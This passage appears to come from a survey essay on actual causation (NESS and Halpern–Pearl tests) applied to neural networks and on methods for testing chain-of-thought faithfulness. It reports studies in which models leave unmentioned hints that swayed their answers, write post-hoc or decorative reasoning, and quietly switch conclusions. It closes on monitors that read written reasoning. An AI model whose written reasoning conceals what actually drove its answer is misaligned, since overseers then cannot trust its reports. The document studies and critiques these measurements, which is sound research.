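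Fumerton and Kress also describe a logical trick that can make anything count as a cause. Let $N$ be a set of conditions sufficient for a fire in someone's basement, and suppose that he is wearing a blue shirt. Now consider the fact that either he is not wearing a blue shirt or $N$ holds. That fact doesn't guarantee a fire by itself, but together with the blue shirt it implies $N$, and so the fire. The shirt is therefore a necessary element of a sufficient set. They propose excluding sets that have something like $N$ hidden inside one of their members.

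Beckers's definitions block the trick more simply, because a set can contain only the values of components already in the model. This protection fails if someone adds a component designed for the trick. Researchers regularly define new components by combining the activations of many neurons, as they do with sparse autoencoders, and usually for good reasons. An auditor using a NESS score should therefore settle the list of components before looking for sufficient sets, and not let the developer add to it afterwards.

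## Can tests for actual causes be run on real models?

NESS begins with sets of conditions that were enough for the output. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl instead revised the but-for test so that the tester can hold some variables at their actual values while changing the suspected cause. Freezing the idle backup in the toy model was such a test. Halpern and Pearl's definition of an actual cause is exact enough for a computer to apply, and researchers have begun to use it on neural networks, though so far on problems much smaller than those a language model poses.

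### The Halpern–Pearl definition

Halpern and Pearl published their best-known version in 2005, and Halpern modified it in 2015. Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026), in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, use the modified version. It starts from a model $M$, which is a list of equations, and a context $u$, which supplies the starting values. A set of variables $X$ with actual values $x$ is an actual cause of an outcome $\varphi$ if it meets three conditions:

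- AC1: $X = x$ and $\varphi$ both happened, or $(M,u) \models X = x$ and $(M,u) \models \varphi$.
- AC2: for some set $W$ of other variables, with actual values $w$, and some different values $x'$ of $X$, we have $(M,u) \models [X \leftarrow x',\, W \leftarrow w]\,\neg\varphi$.
- AC3: no smaller part of $X$ satisfies AC1 and AC2.

Here $\models$ means that the statement after it is true in the model, the arrows mark values that the tester imposes, and $\neg\varphi$ means that the outcome doesn't happen. The set $W$ is the contingency. If $W$ is empty, AC2 is the but-for test. AC3 keeps unnecessary components, such as the idle $A_3$, out of the cause.

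| Model | Changed ($X$) | Held at actual value ($W$) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either enough | $A_1$ off | nothing | 1 |
| Either enough | $A_1$ off | $A_2$ on | 1 |
| Either enough | $A_1$ and $A_2$ off | nothing | 0 |
| Backup | $A_1$ off | nothing | 1 |
| Backup | $A_1$ off | $B$ off | 0 |
| Backup | $A_2$ off | $B$ off | 1 |

When either component is enough to produce the output, neither passes the test alone, but turning off both turns off the output. The pair is therefore the cause, and each component is only part of it. In the backup model, $A_1$ passes alone, with $B$ as the contingency. $A_2$ isn't part of any cause, because every set that passes contains $A_1$, which passes without $A_2$.

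These match the courts' answers for merged and successive fires, as long as we count part of a cause as a cause. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) follows Halpern in doing so.

To freeze a backup, the tester previously had to know where it was. Under AC2, the tester can instead try every contingency. Each variable is changed, held fixed or left free to respond, so $n$ variables give up to $3^n$ combinations.

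### Where it agrees with NESS and where it doesn't

*AUDITA* proves that the two tests identify the same variables in monotone models, in which turning a component on never turns anything later off. Contingencies are unnecessary in such a model because turning components off never raises anything downstream, so holding a variable at its actual value can only help to keep the output on.

To turn the output off, we then have to change at least one variable in every set that was sufficient for it. An actual cause is therefore a smallest possible group of variables that includes at least one member of every minimal sufficient set. In the bus example, where 14 of the twenty people were needed, the minimal sufficient sets are the groups of 14. The actual causes are the groups of seven, since removing seven people leaves only 13. There are 77,520 such groups, and each person belongs to some of them.

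In the general proof, each member of an actual cause must be the only member that breaks some minimal sufficient set, since otherwise we could leave it out. It therefore belongs to that set and passes NESS. For the converse, we start with any member of a minimal sufficient set and add every variable outside that set. This group breaks every other minimal sufficient set, because none of them lies entirely inside the first. If we shrink the group as far as possible while it still breaks every minimal sufficient set, the original member stays, because nothing else in the group breaks the first set. In monotone models, the precision and recall suggested for a NESS score would therefore be the same if we used actual causes instead.

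The proof doesn't cover the toy backup, because turning on $A_1$ turns off $B$. Nor does it cover an example from Beckers, in which

$$E = (C \text{ and } D) \text{ or } A, \qquad A = \text{not } D.$$

Suppose a building's lights, $E$, run on mains power, $D$, if the main switch, $C$, is closed. A generator, $A$, which bypasses the switch, starts when the mains fails. During a power cut, with the switch closed, the generator keeps the lights on.

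The closed switch isn't a NESS cause of the light, because the generator was enough by itself and the switch together with the power cut was not. Under Halpern's modified definition, the switch and the power cut together are an actual cause, and the switch is part of it. Opening the switch alone would leave the lights on, as would restoring the mains alone. Doing both would stop the generator and keep mains power from getting through, so the lights would go out. Beckers used the example against the 2005 version of the definition, which makes the switch a cause by itself because the tester may hold $D$ at a value it didn't have.

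NESS gives the better answer here, since no current went through the switch. The equivalent mistake in a neural network would be to credit a component whose only route to the output was closed on this input. An auditor who uses actual causes can reduce this risk by reporting whole sets. "The switch and the power cut" is at least puzzling enough to make someone check, while listing the members separately would hide the problem.

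The modified definition handles the case of a hiker who ducks to avoid a boulder better than plain NESS does. Without the boulder, he survives whether or not we hold his ducking fixed, so the boulder isn't a cause of his survival.

### Legal cases in a model checker

In *A Causal Model Checker for Legal Cases*, Liepiņa, de Lima and colleagues (2026) present a program that takes the equations for a case and works out what counts as a cause under each of six definitions. They tried it on five legal disputes and one hypothetical war crime. The table compares three of the definitions. "Stepwise" NESS applies the NESS test to one link of a causal chain at a time.

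| Case | Possible cause | Expected answer | Plain NESS | Stepwise NESS | Actual cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos, any two of three exposures enough | One exposure | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only as part of a pair |
| One gene behind both smoking and cancer | Smoking | No | Yes | No | No |
| Two gunmen in succession | Shots fired after the death | No | Yes | No | No |
| Parents refuse a child's chemotherapy | The refusal | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
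| Defective brakes that the driver never used | The defect | No | Yes | No | No |
| Soldier shoots a prisoner; his sergeant would have | The soldier's shot | Yes | No | No | Yes |

No definition gives the expected answer in every case. The definition of actual cause fails to do so only for the single asbestos exposure, and it would succeed there if parts of causes counted as causes. The stepwise test doesn't give the expected answer in the soldier case because the prisoner would have died either way, which is the objection Beckers raised against Halpern's version of NESS.

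The asbestos example is named after *Fairchild* but leaves out the uncertainty about whose dust caused the disease. The smoking example uses a theory that tobacco companies put forward and the judges rejected.

The result also depends heavily on the choice of equations, which is more worrying for an audit. For the car, Liepiņa and colleagues include a variable for whether the brakes failed in use. It was off because the driver never pressed the pedal, and holding it off makes the driver's inaction, but not the defect, a cause. If we omit that variable and write only that the car stops when the driver brakes and the brakes work, the two failures play the same role, like the merged fires.

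Suppose the soldier refuses to shoot and the sergeant shoots instead. Under the definition of actual cause, the soldier's refusal caused the death, because the equations include a separate variable for whether his bullet hit. The tester can make him shoot while holding that variable at "no hit", so nobody kills the prisoner. Beckers's equations for the trainee assassin describe the same situation without a variable for hitting, and under them the refusal isn't a cause. A neural network has many such intermediate values, and an auditor who groups neurons into larger units decides which of them the test can hold fixed.

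The program answers each query exactly, but the largest case has eight variables. The slowest query took almost ten seconds on a laptop. All queries about actual causes took less than half a second.

### How much of a cause?

Hana Chockler and Halpern proposed a degree of responsibility in 2004. AUDITA calculates it for the modified definition as

$$\rho = \frac{1}{|X| + |W|},$$

using whichever cause and contingency give a component the highest value. If the output needs both $A_1$ and $A_2$, each scores 1. If either is enough, each scores 1/2, so responsibility preserves a distinction that the Shapley value loses. Each person pushing the bus scores 1/7, and the scores needn't add up to 1.

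The early fire burned the house down alone, but it also scores 1/2, the same as each merged fire, because its cause has one member and its contingency has one. Strobel and colleagues use a different formula. They divide 1 by one more than the size of the contingency, which gives the pair of merged fires a score of 1 as a set.

AUDITA gives the early fire a score of 1 by adding a step before the counterfactual test. It analyzes the commands that AI agents and robots send one another, and it first checks the record to see whether each command's intended effect occurred, discarding commands whose effects did not. This is the same evidence as the value of $B$ in the toy backup. Because this step removes preempted commands, the proof about monotone models applies to the system's test cases.

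On simulated robot accidents with known causes, AUDITA made no errors. The correct answers came from the same definition of responsibility, so this shows only that the program computes the definition properly, and whether the definition is right remains untested. A more informative test used language models solving maths problems together. In 138 of 145 failures, both the model that made the mistake and the model assigned to combine the answers were causes, so a report naming only one cause would have left out the other.

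AUDITA reruns the event to confirm each cause before reporting it. For models on outside servers, where reruns can differ, the confirmation is only statistical. Its search for causes took 15 seconds with 12 candidate commands and 62 seconds with 14, roughly doubling with each added command. At that rate, 30 candidates would take about seven weeks.

### Finding every cause of a prediction

Strobel and colleagues went further with a faster search. They explained a network's prediction in terms of yes-or-no inputs and added equations for how those inputs affect one another.

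In their example, a bank's network estimates an applicant's risk of default at 0.66, and anything from 0.5 up counts as high risk. The applicant has a high income, high expenses and negative cashflow, but no unsecured exposure and no guarantor. Changing high expenses to low reduces the risk to 0.41, so high expenses are a cause. Changing negative cashflow to positive isn't enough by itself, because under this applicant's equations it gives the applicant unsecured exposure, which keeps the risk high. If the tester makes the same change while holding unsecured exposure at "no", the risk falls below 0.5, so negative cashflow is also a cause. Unsecured exposure corresponds to the idle backup.

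Trying every contingency one by one would soon become impossible, so the program uses a method called branch and bound. For each candidate cause, it first leaves open whether each other variable is held fixed or responds freely. It then calculates a lower and an upper limit for the network's output across all those possibilities at once.

If the lower limit is above the threshold, no contingency can change the decision, and the program drops the candidate. If the upper limit is below the threshold, the candidate passes AC2. Otherwise the program picks an undecided variable, splits the problem into a case where it is held and a case where it isn't, and calculates the limits again. For the missing guarantor in the loan example, the first limits were 0.35 and 0.83, on either side of the 0.5 threshold. After one split, both ranges lay above 0.5, so the lack of a guarantor was not a cause.

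The program tests small sets first and skips any set that contains a cause it has already found, so the causes it reports satisfy AC3. Strobel and colleagues prove that it finds every actual cause and the smallest contingency for each. In the worst case it does more work than trying every possibility, so its speed depends on ruling out large groups of possibilities early.

On artificial problems with a limit of three minutes each, the method finished every run with up to 28 variables, where there are about $2.3 \times 10^{13}$ combinations of cause and contingency. A third of the runs failed to finish at 30 variables, and all of them failed at 34. Exhaustive search stopped working beyond 20 variables. With ten variables, increasing the network from 96 to 8,160 neurons made little difference to the running time, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to explain a large network in terms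 of a few inputs.

Of the 115 runs that finished, 68.7% had more than one actual cause, 13.0% had exactly one and 18.3% had none. A run could have none because the outcome tested was "the output stays within 0.3 of its actual value", and for some networks no input could move the output further than that. Almost 30% of runs had 15 or more causes. An explanation that gives a single cause would therefore usually be incomplete, though the tests used random artificial problems, which may exaggerate how often this happens.

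### Who gets checked for errors in food assistance?

Strobel and colleagues also studied a real-world decision. The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, the largest food-assistance programme in the United States, rechecks a small sample of households to see whether officials made mistakes with their benefits. The researchers trained a network to predict which cases contained errors, then looked for the causes of its decisions to flag households.

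The 20 yes-or-no variables came from the federal eligibility rules. Ten were basic facts, such as whether the household had an elderly member. The other ten, such as whether it had an elderly or disabled member, followed from those. The flagged households in the test data had only 11 different profiles, and the program found all the causes for each in about five seconds.

The median profile had 23 actual causes. When the researchers ignored the links between variables and changed each one independently, the median rose to 50. Of the 1,118 causes they found this way, 14.9% were spurious, meaning that the change no longer altered the decision once the derived facts had updated. Only about 15% exactly matched a cause found with the links in place. In the artificial problems, 5.0% were spurious, so neither 14.9% nor 5.0% is a general rate.

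Whether "spurious" is the right word depends on the question. Covert and colleagues insisted that removal methods explain the model and not the world. A network can receive "has an elderly member: yes" and "has an elderly or disabled member: no" together, even though no household fits that description. If changing one input alone changes the decision, the network did respond to that input. The 14.9% are mistakes about whether different circumstances would have changed the decision, which is probably what the household wants to know, but an engineer looking for a fault in the network might want to keep them.

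The network was also a poor predictor, right 62.8% of the time, while always guessing the more common answer would have been right 60.3%. This doesn't affect the search, which finds the causes of a bad decision as readily as those of a good one. But few households could use 23 separate causes, and the definition doesn't help anyone choose among them.

### Pixels, samples and obstacles

Other researchers have accepted weaker guarantees to handle larger problems. Kelly and Chockler explain image classifiers with three kinds of pixel set. A sufficient explanation is a minimal set that preserves the original label when all other pixels are masked. A necessary explanation is a minimal set whose masking changes the label. A complete explanation meets both conditions. These definitions are similar to ERASER's two scores but stricter, because they require the sets to be minimal.

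Finding such sets exactly is intractable, so their program ranks pixels by approximate responsibility and adds them in order until the set passes. This took about six seconds per image on ResNet50, a common image classifier. The program checks that the final set meets the conditions but can't guarantee that it is minimal.

One of their images shows why results about monotone models don't apply to the network. A few pixels were enough for the network to classify the image as a ladybird. After the researchers restored a handful more from the same photograph, it classified the image as a young newt.

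Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, replace the search with sampling. AC2 requires only that some contingency reveals the cause. Their method instead picks contingencies at random and averages how strongly the candidate matters across them. They prove that, under certain conditions, this average is above zero exactly when the candidate is an actual cause. In their tests, exact search exceeded its one-hour limit at 17 variables. Sampling continued to somewhere between 73 and 145 variables, and was correct about 85% of the time with as many as 89 variables.

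They admit that sampling can miss a rare contingency. Suppose a component has an effect only when the tester holds 8 particular backups fixed and leaves 12 other components free to pass on its signal. If each of these 20 has an even chance of being held fixed, only about one sample in a million ($2^{20}$) will show the effect.

*Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026) separates two reasons for explaining a failure. An engineer who wants to reproduce the failure needs a sufficient set of causes, while one who wants to avoid it needs a necessary set. In one simulation, obstacles 3, 5 and 6 were enough to reproduce a self-driving car's crash. Removing obstacle 3 alone didn't prevent the crash, because obstacles 1, 5 and 6 were also enough to cause it, but removing obstacles 1 and 3 together did.

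Their program estimates each obstacle's responsibility from 50 random trials, removes obstacles in order of responsibility until the crash no longer happens, and then puts back any it didn't need to remove. It always finds a necessary set, as long as the car wouldn't crash on an empty track. On every track, with 15 to 19 obstacles, it needed fewer simulations on average than an exhaustive search, though sometimes only slightly fewer.

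The image method and the car method both use the vocabulary of actual causes, but neither includes any variables between the inputs and the outcome, so there is no idle variable to hold fixed. Both work only from the results of removals, and therefore can't distinguish a backup from a second cause.

### How far is this from a language model?

| Method | What it tests | Size reached | What it guarantees |
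|---|---|---|---|
| Liepiņa and colleagues | Facts in a legal case | 8 | Exact answers |
| AUDITA | Commands between agents | 14 | Exact search, each cause confirmed by a rerun |
| Yaacov and colleagues | Obstacles on a track | 19 | One set whose removal prevents the crash |
| Strobel and colleagues | Yes-or-no inputs | 28 | Every actual cause |
| Urbaniak and colleagues | Variables in a probabilistic model | 89, at about 85% correct | A score that sampling estimates |
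| Kelly and Chockler | Pixels | About 50,000 | A set that passes but may not be minimal |

None of these studies tests the components inside a language model. Even GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, and treating each as on or off gives up to $3^{144}$ combinations, or about $5 \times 10^{68}$. Wang and colleagues' circuit of 26 heads is within the range that Strobel and colleagues reached, but trying all its combinations at a thousand runs per second would take about 80 years for a single prompt. Branch and bound might reduce that time enormously, but limits on a network's output tend to loosen as they pass through more layers, and looser limits rule out fewer combinations. A search confined to the circuit also couldn't find a cause outside it.

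Real components also take a range of values, rather than just being on or off. AC2 allows the suspected cause to be set to any value other than its actual one, and for almost any component, some extreme activation will probably change the output. Nearly every component would then count as a cause by itself, so an auditor has to restrict the permitted values, as with NESS.

Limiting the search to small sets makes it feasible. With at most two heads changed and two held, a search of GPT-2 small would test about 106 million combinations per prompt. But that search would find no cause for the bus, where the smallest cause has seven members. In Strobel and colleagues' artificial problems, about 40% of actual causes had more than eight members.

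Approximate methods are much better at showing that something mattered than that it didn't. Once someone proposes a cause and a contingency, a single rerun can confirm AC2. Failing to find a contingency proves little unless the search was exhaustive. AC3 is hard to confirm for the same reason, since it requires that no smaller set satisfies AC2 under any contingency.

Gong and colleagues came close to such a test when they removed GPT-2 small's three name movers and froze the eight backups. If the outcome is that the model prefers the right name by at least 2 points, then, going by their averages, it still holds when only the name movers are removed. Freezing the backups as well lowers the preference to 1.72, so the three heads satisfy AC2 with the backups as the contingency. If the outcome is only that the model prefers the right name at all, the heads fail AC2 with that contingency, because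 the preference is still positive. Even with the 2-point threshold, nobody has shown that all three heads are needed. To rule out just one of them as a cause by itself, a tester would have to consider $2^{143}$ contingencies among the other heads.

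## Do tests of written reasoning make the same mistakes?

Nobody can yet search a whole language model for actual causes, but anyone who can prompt a model can edit its written reasoning, because that reasoning is text. Researchers test it in two main ways. They change or delete a step and see whether the answer changes, or they plant a hint in the question and see whether the reasoning mentions using it. Deleting a step is a but-for test, so if the reasoning contains two sound arguments for the same answer, deleting one may leave the answer unchanged and make that argument look irrelevant even if the model used it. Hint tests mostly avoid this mistake, but only because they discard the cases where it could arise.

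### Deleting one step

Suppose a model has to find 15% of 80. It writes that 10% is 8 and 5% is 4, which makes 12. It then multiplies 80 by 0.15, gets 12 again, and answers 12. If we delete either calculation, the other still gives 12, so neither passes the but-for test. A tester who deletes one at a time would conclude that the reasoning had no effect on the answer.

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, ran this kind of test on 16 models. They deleted one sentence of the reasoning, gave the model the question and the remaining sentences, and recorded whether the answer changed. They also gave it each sentence alone. Necessity is the share of sentences whose deletion changes the answer, and sufficiency is the share that recover the answer alone. Their score combines the two:

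$$\text{SLRC} = \text{necessity} \times (1 - \text{sufficiency}).$$

If the answer needs both of two steps, the score is $1 \times (1 - 0) = 1$. If either step is enough, the score is $0 \times (1 - 1) = 0$. Filler that the model ignores also scores 0, because the question stays in the prompt and the model can answer it from scratch. A score of 0 can therefore mean that the reasoning contains two sufficient steps or that it contains none.

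| Model | Task | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Is a review positive or negative? | 0.1% | 98.2% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | Is a review positive or negative? | 37.1% | 60.7% |
| o4-mini | Is a review positive or negative? | 88.3% | 1.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | School maths (GSM8K) | 3.6% | 93.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled 32B version | School maths (GSM8K) | 91.3% | 5.7% |

Basu and Chakraborty conclude that most of the models write decorative reasoning, and that o4-mini and the DeepSeek-R1 models are the main exceptions. But the o4-mini figures look too good. A model that guessed between "positive" and "negative" would recover its original answer about half the time, while o4-mini, which could still read the review, did so only 1.6% of the time. This suggests that the shortened prompts often produced no readable answer, which the score would count as a changed one. Errors in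 reading answers can greatly affect the score. When Basu and Chakraborty fixed the program that read answers on a news-sorting task, Claude Opus's necessity rate fell from 73% to 3.5%.

Reasoning raised DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy on the maths problems by 55 points, so on at least half of them the right answer depended on the reasoning as a whole. Yet deleting any one step hardly ever changed the answer. Basu and Chakraborty call this pattern "scaffolding" and say that the individual steps are arbitrary. But we should also expect it if the steps duplicate each other, just as no one person is needed when twenty people push a bus that fourteen could have moved.

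### Would redundancy need a thousand routes?

Basu and Chakraborty anticipated this objection and tried to answer it with a bound. Suppose a model has $k$ independent routes to its answer, each enough alone. Deleting one step disrupts at most $1/k$ of the routes, so they argue that

$$\text{necessity} \le \frac{1}{k}, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad k \le \left\lceil \frac{1}{\text{necessity}} \right\rceil.$$

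The paper infers about three routes to the answer from MiniMax's score of 37%, and about one from DeepSeek-R1's 91%. GPT-5.4's 0.1% would imply 1,000 routes, an absurd number for deciding whether a review is positive, so the paper rejects redundancy as an explanation of GPT-5.4's low score.

The paper takes the inequality to mean that GPT-5.4 has at least 1,000 routes, but it actually means that the model has at most 1,000. Two routes would satisfy it.

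The previous step is also mistaken, because it equates the share of routes that a deletion disrupts with the chance that the answer changes. With two complete routes that share no steps, like the two calculations of 15%, necessity is 0, not 1/2. It is also 0 with more such routes, so a rate near zero is expected with as few as two.

The intermediate rates don't measure the number of routes either, because they are averages over many questions. MiniMax would score 37% if it needed every step on 37% of the reviews and had two complete routes on the rest, without ever having three. DeepSeek-R1's 91% is more informative because, if deletion is a fair test, it rules out widespread redundancy. Deleting redundant steps would have left the answer unchanged.

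Deletion is a fair test only under two further assumptions, which Basu and Chakraborty state. The model must always give the same answer to the same text, and it must treat the shortened text as genuine reasoning. If the model fills in the missing step, the test underestimates that step's effect on the answer.

### What happens to the steps that follow?

A deletion test can also fail when there is only one route to the answer. Suppose the model writes "10% is 8 and 5% is 4", then "8 + 4 = 12", then answers 12. If the tester deletes only the first sentence, the model can still copy the 12 from the second, even though it used the first to produce the second. A test that leaves later steps in place measures a step's direct effect, but most steps in a good argument affect the answer through the steps after them. Low necessity is therefore weak evidence that a step is decorative or that it is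 redundant.

Other tests treat the later steps differently, and each leaves its own doubt when the answer stays the same.

| Later steps | Why a real cause may seem to do nothing |
|---|---|
| Left in place | They already contain its result |
| Deleted as well | Earlier steps were enough |
| Written again by the model | The model repairs the damage or finds another route |

*LIFT* (2025) gives the formula for a truncation test, first proposed in 2023, that deletes step $i$ and everything after it:

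$$\log p(a \mid q, r_1, \dots, r_n) - \log p(a \mid q, r_1, \dots, r_{i-1}),$$

where $q$ is the question, $r_1$ to $r_n$ are the steps and $a$ is the answer. Cutting from the first step removes both calculations of 15% together, so this test can find a pair that single deletions miss. It can't show which of them mattered.

In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) corrupt one step of a model's reasoning, cut off the rest, and measure how far the model's lead for the right answer shrinks. On a logic task, the lead fell by 84% for Llama but grew by 52% for Gemma, although Gemma answered 99% of the questions correctly. Ye and colleagues call Gemma's reasoning a rationalisation after the fact. The corrupted and shortened text did help Gemma more than the full original, but reasoning that hinders an answer still has an effect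 on it.

In *Project Ariadne*, Khanzadeh (2026) contradicted the first step of a model's reasoning and had the model write the rest again. In an audit of 30 pieces of reasoning, the answer stayed essentially the same in 96% of science questions but only 20% of maths questions. Khanzadeh takes an unchanged answer as proof of "reasoning theater", but also notes that the models often spotted the contradiction in a later step and went back to their original view. Those later steps acted as backups. If a model corrects an error in its written reasoning and then answers correctly, that reasoning probably contributed to the answer.

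Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, go further and require the new continuation to differ in meaning from the original. They discard a step if other continuations still reach a valid result often enough. In one version this cut reasoning on school maths from 8.1 steps to 2.0 on average, while accuracy rose from 90% to 97%. This is a good way to shorten reasoning, but it can discard steps that produced the original answer. A step can produce an answer even if another could have replaced it, just as the trainee assassin caused the death even though his supervisor was ready to shoot.

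### Testing each step twice

In *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) designed the True-Thinking Score, which can detect redundancy. They slightly alter the numbers in a step and measure how much the model's confidence in its original answer changes. They do this once with the earlier steps intact, to test necessity, and once with the numbers in the earlier steps also altered, to test sufficiency. The score averages the sizes of the two effects.

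In the 15% example, altering the second calculation has little effect if the first is intact, but if the first is wrong, an intact second calculation can still lead to the right answer. The second calculation therefore scores about 1/2, whereas a deletion test would give it 0.

To score a step, the tester asks for an answer immediately after it. If the answer needs two steps, the model can't give it after only one.

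| How two steps combine | Score of the earlier step | Score of the later step |
|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 1 | 1/2 |
| Both are needed | 0 | 1/2 |

The later step scores 1/2 in both rows, so the average, like Shapley values, doesn't distinguish between them, although the separate effects do. When both steps are necessary, the earlier one scores 0, which may partly explain why Zhao and colleagues found that later steps tend to score higher.

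On a set of competition maths problems, about 35% of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 60% of those by Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less. These steps had almost no effect in either test, so they are more likely to be decorative than steps that can merely be deleted without changing the answer. Some may still be early steps that the model needed later.

A high score doesn't show that the model used the step in the original run. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a tester corrupts a calculation, and the model then follows the self-check that comes after it. In the original run the calculation was correct, so the check may have been idle, like a fire that reaches a house that has already burned down. The score can identify a step that could have produced the answer, but not whether that step was a redundant cause or an idle backup.

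### Which cases does a hint test count?

In a hint test, researchers add something like "a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A" to a multiple-choice question. If the model switches to A, its reasoning should mention the professor. The best-known study of this kind is Yanda Chen and colleagues' *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), its main result was that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that influenced it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

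According to Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, the 2025 study's percentages cover only pairs of runs in which adding the hint changed the answer to the hinted one. Later work follows the same rule, including *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025), where the hint is also never the answer the model had already given. So the hint has to pass a but-for test before anyone checks whether the reasoning mentions it.

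Young's study shows how much this leaves out. Young gave 12 open-weight models 498 questions, once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint. Of the 35,856 runs with hints, 10,276 (29%) counted as influenced. Each model acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of its influenced runs, depending on the model. In the 71% of runs not counted as influenced, many hints surely had no effect, but some probably strengthened an answer that the model was also reaching by itself. Hiding such a hint would not count against a model in this test.

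The total amount of hidden influence must therefore be larger than these tests count. The effect on the percentage is less certain. Pan and Pan derived a useful formula for a different filter, which keeps only correct answers and raised one model's faithfulness score on arithmetic by 7.4 points. The same algebra works here. Among all cases where a hint contributed, let $A = 1$ if the reasoning admits it and $F = 1$ if the hint changed the answer. Then

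$$P(A = 1 \mid F = 1) - P(A = 1) = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(A, F)}{P(F = 1)}.$$

If models acknowledge hints more often when the hints changed the answer, the covariance is positive and the published rate is too high. Suppose hints contributed in 100 cases and changed the answer in 50 of them. If the model acknowledges the hint in 20 of those 50 cases and in 5 of the other 50, the published rate is 20 out of 50, or 40%, but the true rate is 25 out of 100, or 25%.

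That direction seems more likely, because a model with a plausible argument for the same answer has less reason to mention the professor. Young cites a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. This fits, because helpful hints agree more often with the model's own reasoning. But some of the helpful hints may have contributed nothing to the answer, in which case it was accurate not to mention them.

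Chance creates an error in the opposite direction. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) collected problems that a model first got wrong, then got right after receiving a hint towards the correct answer, without mentioning the hint. When the model tried these problems once more without any hint, it solved 59% of them. Some of the hints' apparent influence was therefore due to chance, and a model isn't concealing anything when it leaves out a hint that had no effect. This problem should be smaller when the hint points to a wrong answer, since a model is less likely to give that particular answer by chance.

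Overdetermination can also return after the filtering. Young's companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), describes reasoning that mentions the professor's suggestion, does a calculation and reaches the same answer. A program that searches for mentions of the hint counts this reasoning as faithful, but a language model acting as judge counts it as unfaithful because it doesn't give the hint as a reason. If both the hint and the calculation contributed, neither verdict is quite right. Across the same 10,276 cases, the choice of classifier changed the overall faithfulness rate by up to 12.9 percentage points.

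Zaman and Srivastava object that leaving out a hint may make reasoning incomplete without making it false. A driver who truthfully admits running a red light has still given a partial account if the other driver failed to signal. When they sampled one small model's reasoning 16 times, its chance of mentioning the professor at least once rose to nearly 90%. But a model that mentioned the professor in only 13% of samples would reach 89% over 16 attempts, and a user normally reads one.

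### Planting a bad argument

Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, test the reasoning as a whole. They used another language model to write flawed arguments for 7,186 problems, placed each argument at the start of the tested model's reasoning as if that model had written it, and let the model continue. They compared this run with a normal one and called the model faithful on that problem if it met two conditions. In both runs, the reasoning and the answer had to support the same conclusion or openly explain a change. The planted argument also had to change the conclusion of either the reasoning or the answer.

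Twelve open models failed on 49.7% of the cases counted. Pass rates ranged from 26% for Magistral-Small to 73% for Qwen3-32B, and from 24% on programming to 70% on legal questions. Most failures occurred because the model's output was inconsistent after the planted argument, often because it returned to a different conclusion without mentioning the change. Less often, the planted argument had no influence.

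A quiet correction is useful evidence because, if the text supports one answer and the model gives another, something outside the text must have helped to produce that answer. But the test also penalises open corrections. A careful model with a second sound line of reasoning would point out the planted mistake and return to its original conclusion. Under the published definition it would fail, because neither its reasoning nor its answer has switched to a different conclusion.

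RFEval can't distinguish a redundant step from an idle one because it doesn't test steps individually. It shows whether new text can steer the model, but not which parts of the original text did. Like the hint tests, it also excludes cases where the planted argument supports the answer the model would have given anyway.

The distilled DeepSeek-R1 model that scored 91% for necessity on school maths passes only 33% of RFEval's maths cases, some of which come from the same dataset. The two papers' findings on training also differ. Basu and Chakraborty credit faithful reasoning to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. Han and colleagues found that adding it after ordinary fine-tuning lowered RFEval scores from 60% to 46% in one model family and from 61% to 51% in another. These findings could both be right, because the necessity test measures whether the answer depends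 on the written steps, while RFEval measures whether the reasoning stays coherent after sabotage.

### Removing what the answer and the reasoning share

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, run a model on a question twice, once answering directly and once after written reasoning. In each run, they use a sparse autoencoder to list the internal features active at the position where the model gives its answer. They then remove the features that appear on both lists from the model's direct run and measure how much the answer's probability falls, $\Delta p$.

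Across five models and four datasets, removing shared features had a large effect, while removing the same number of random unshared features had almost none. For Qwen3-8B on a logic dataset, the shared features accounted for 96% of the effect of removing every active feature. The effect was usually strongest in the middle to late layers. The amount of overlap predicted the size of the effect poorly, since cases with above-average overlap were only 8% more likely than usual to have an above-average effect.

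The test uses only cases where the model gives the same answer with and without reasoning, so it keeps many of the overdetermined cases that hint tests discard. But it can't show what the reasoning did in those cases, because the direct run contains no written reasoning. Similarly, removing the oxygen from a house would put out either of two fires in it, but wouldn't show whether the second fire had burned anything.

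Wang and colleagues also removed the shared features from the run with reasoning and found a similarly large effect. But even in that run, the features could have come from the written steps or directly from the question. The same features could be active at the answer whether the written argument was redundant or idle. To tell these cases apart, a tester would have to trace the features back to particular steps in the original run.

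*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) takes a step towards such a test by blocking the model's attention between parts of the text. One of its measures works less well when the model is almost certain of its answer, which is when redundancy is hardest to detect from probabilities.

### Does a monitor need causes?

Some researchers want to monitor models by having a person or program read the models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. They might reply that it doesn't matter whether a step was a redundant cause or not a cause at all, because a monitor gains nothing by reading a step if deleting it makes no difference to what the model does. Zhao and colleagues worry that such steps could even mislead.

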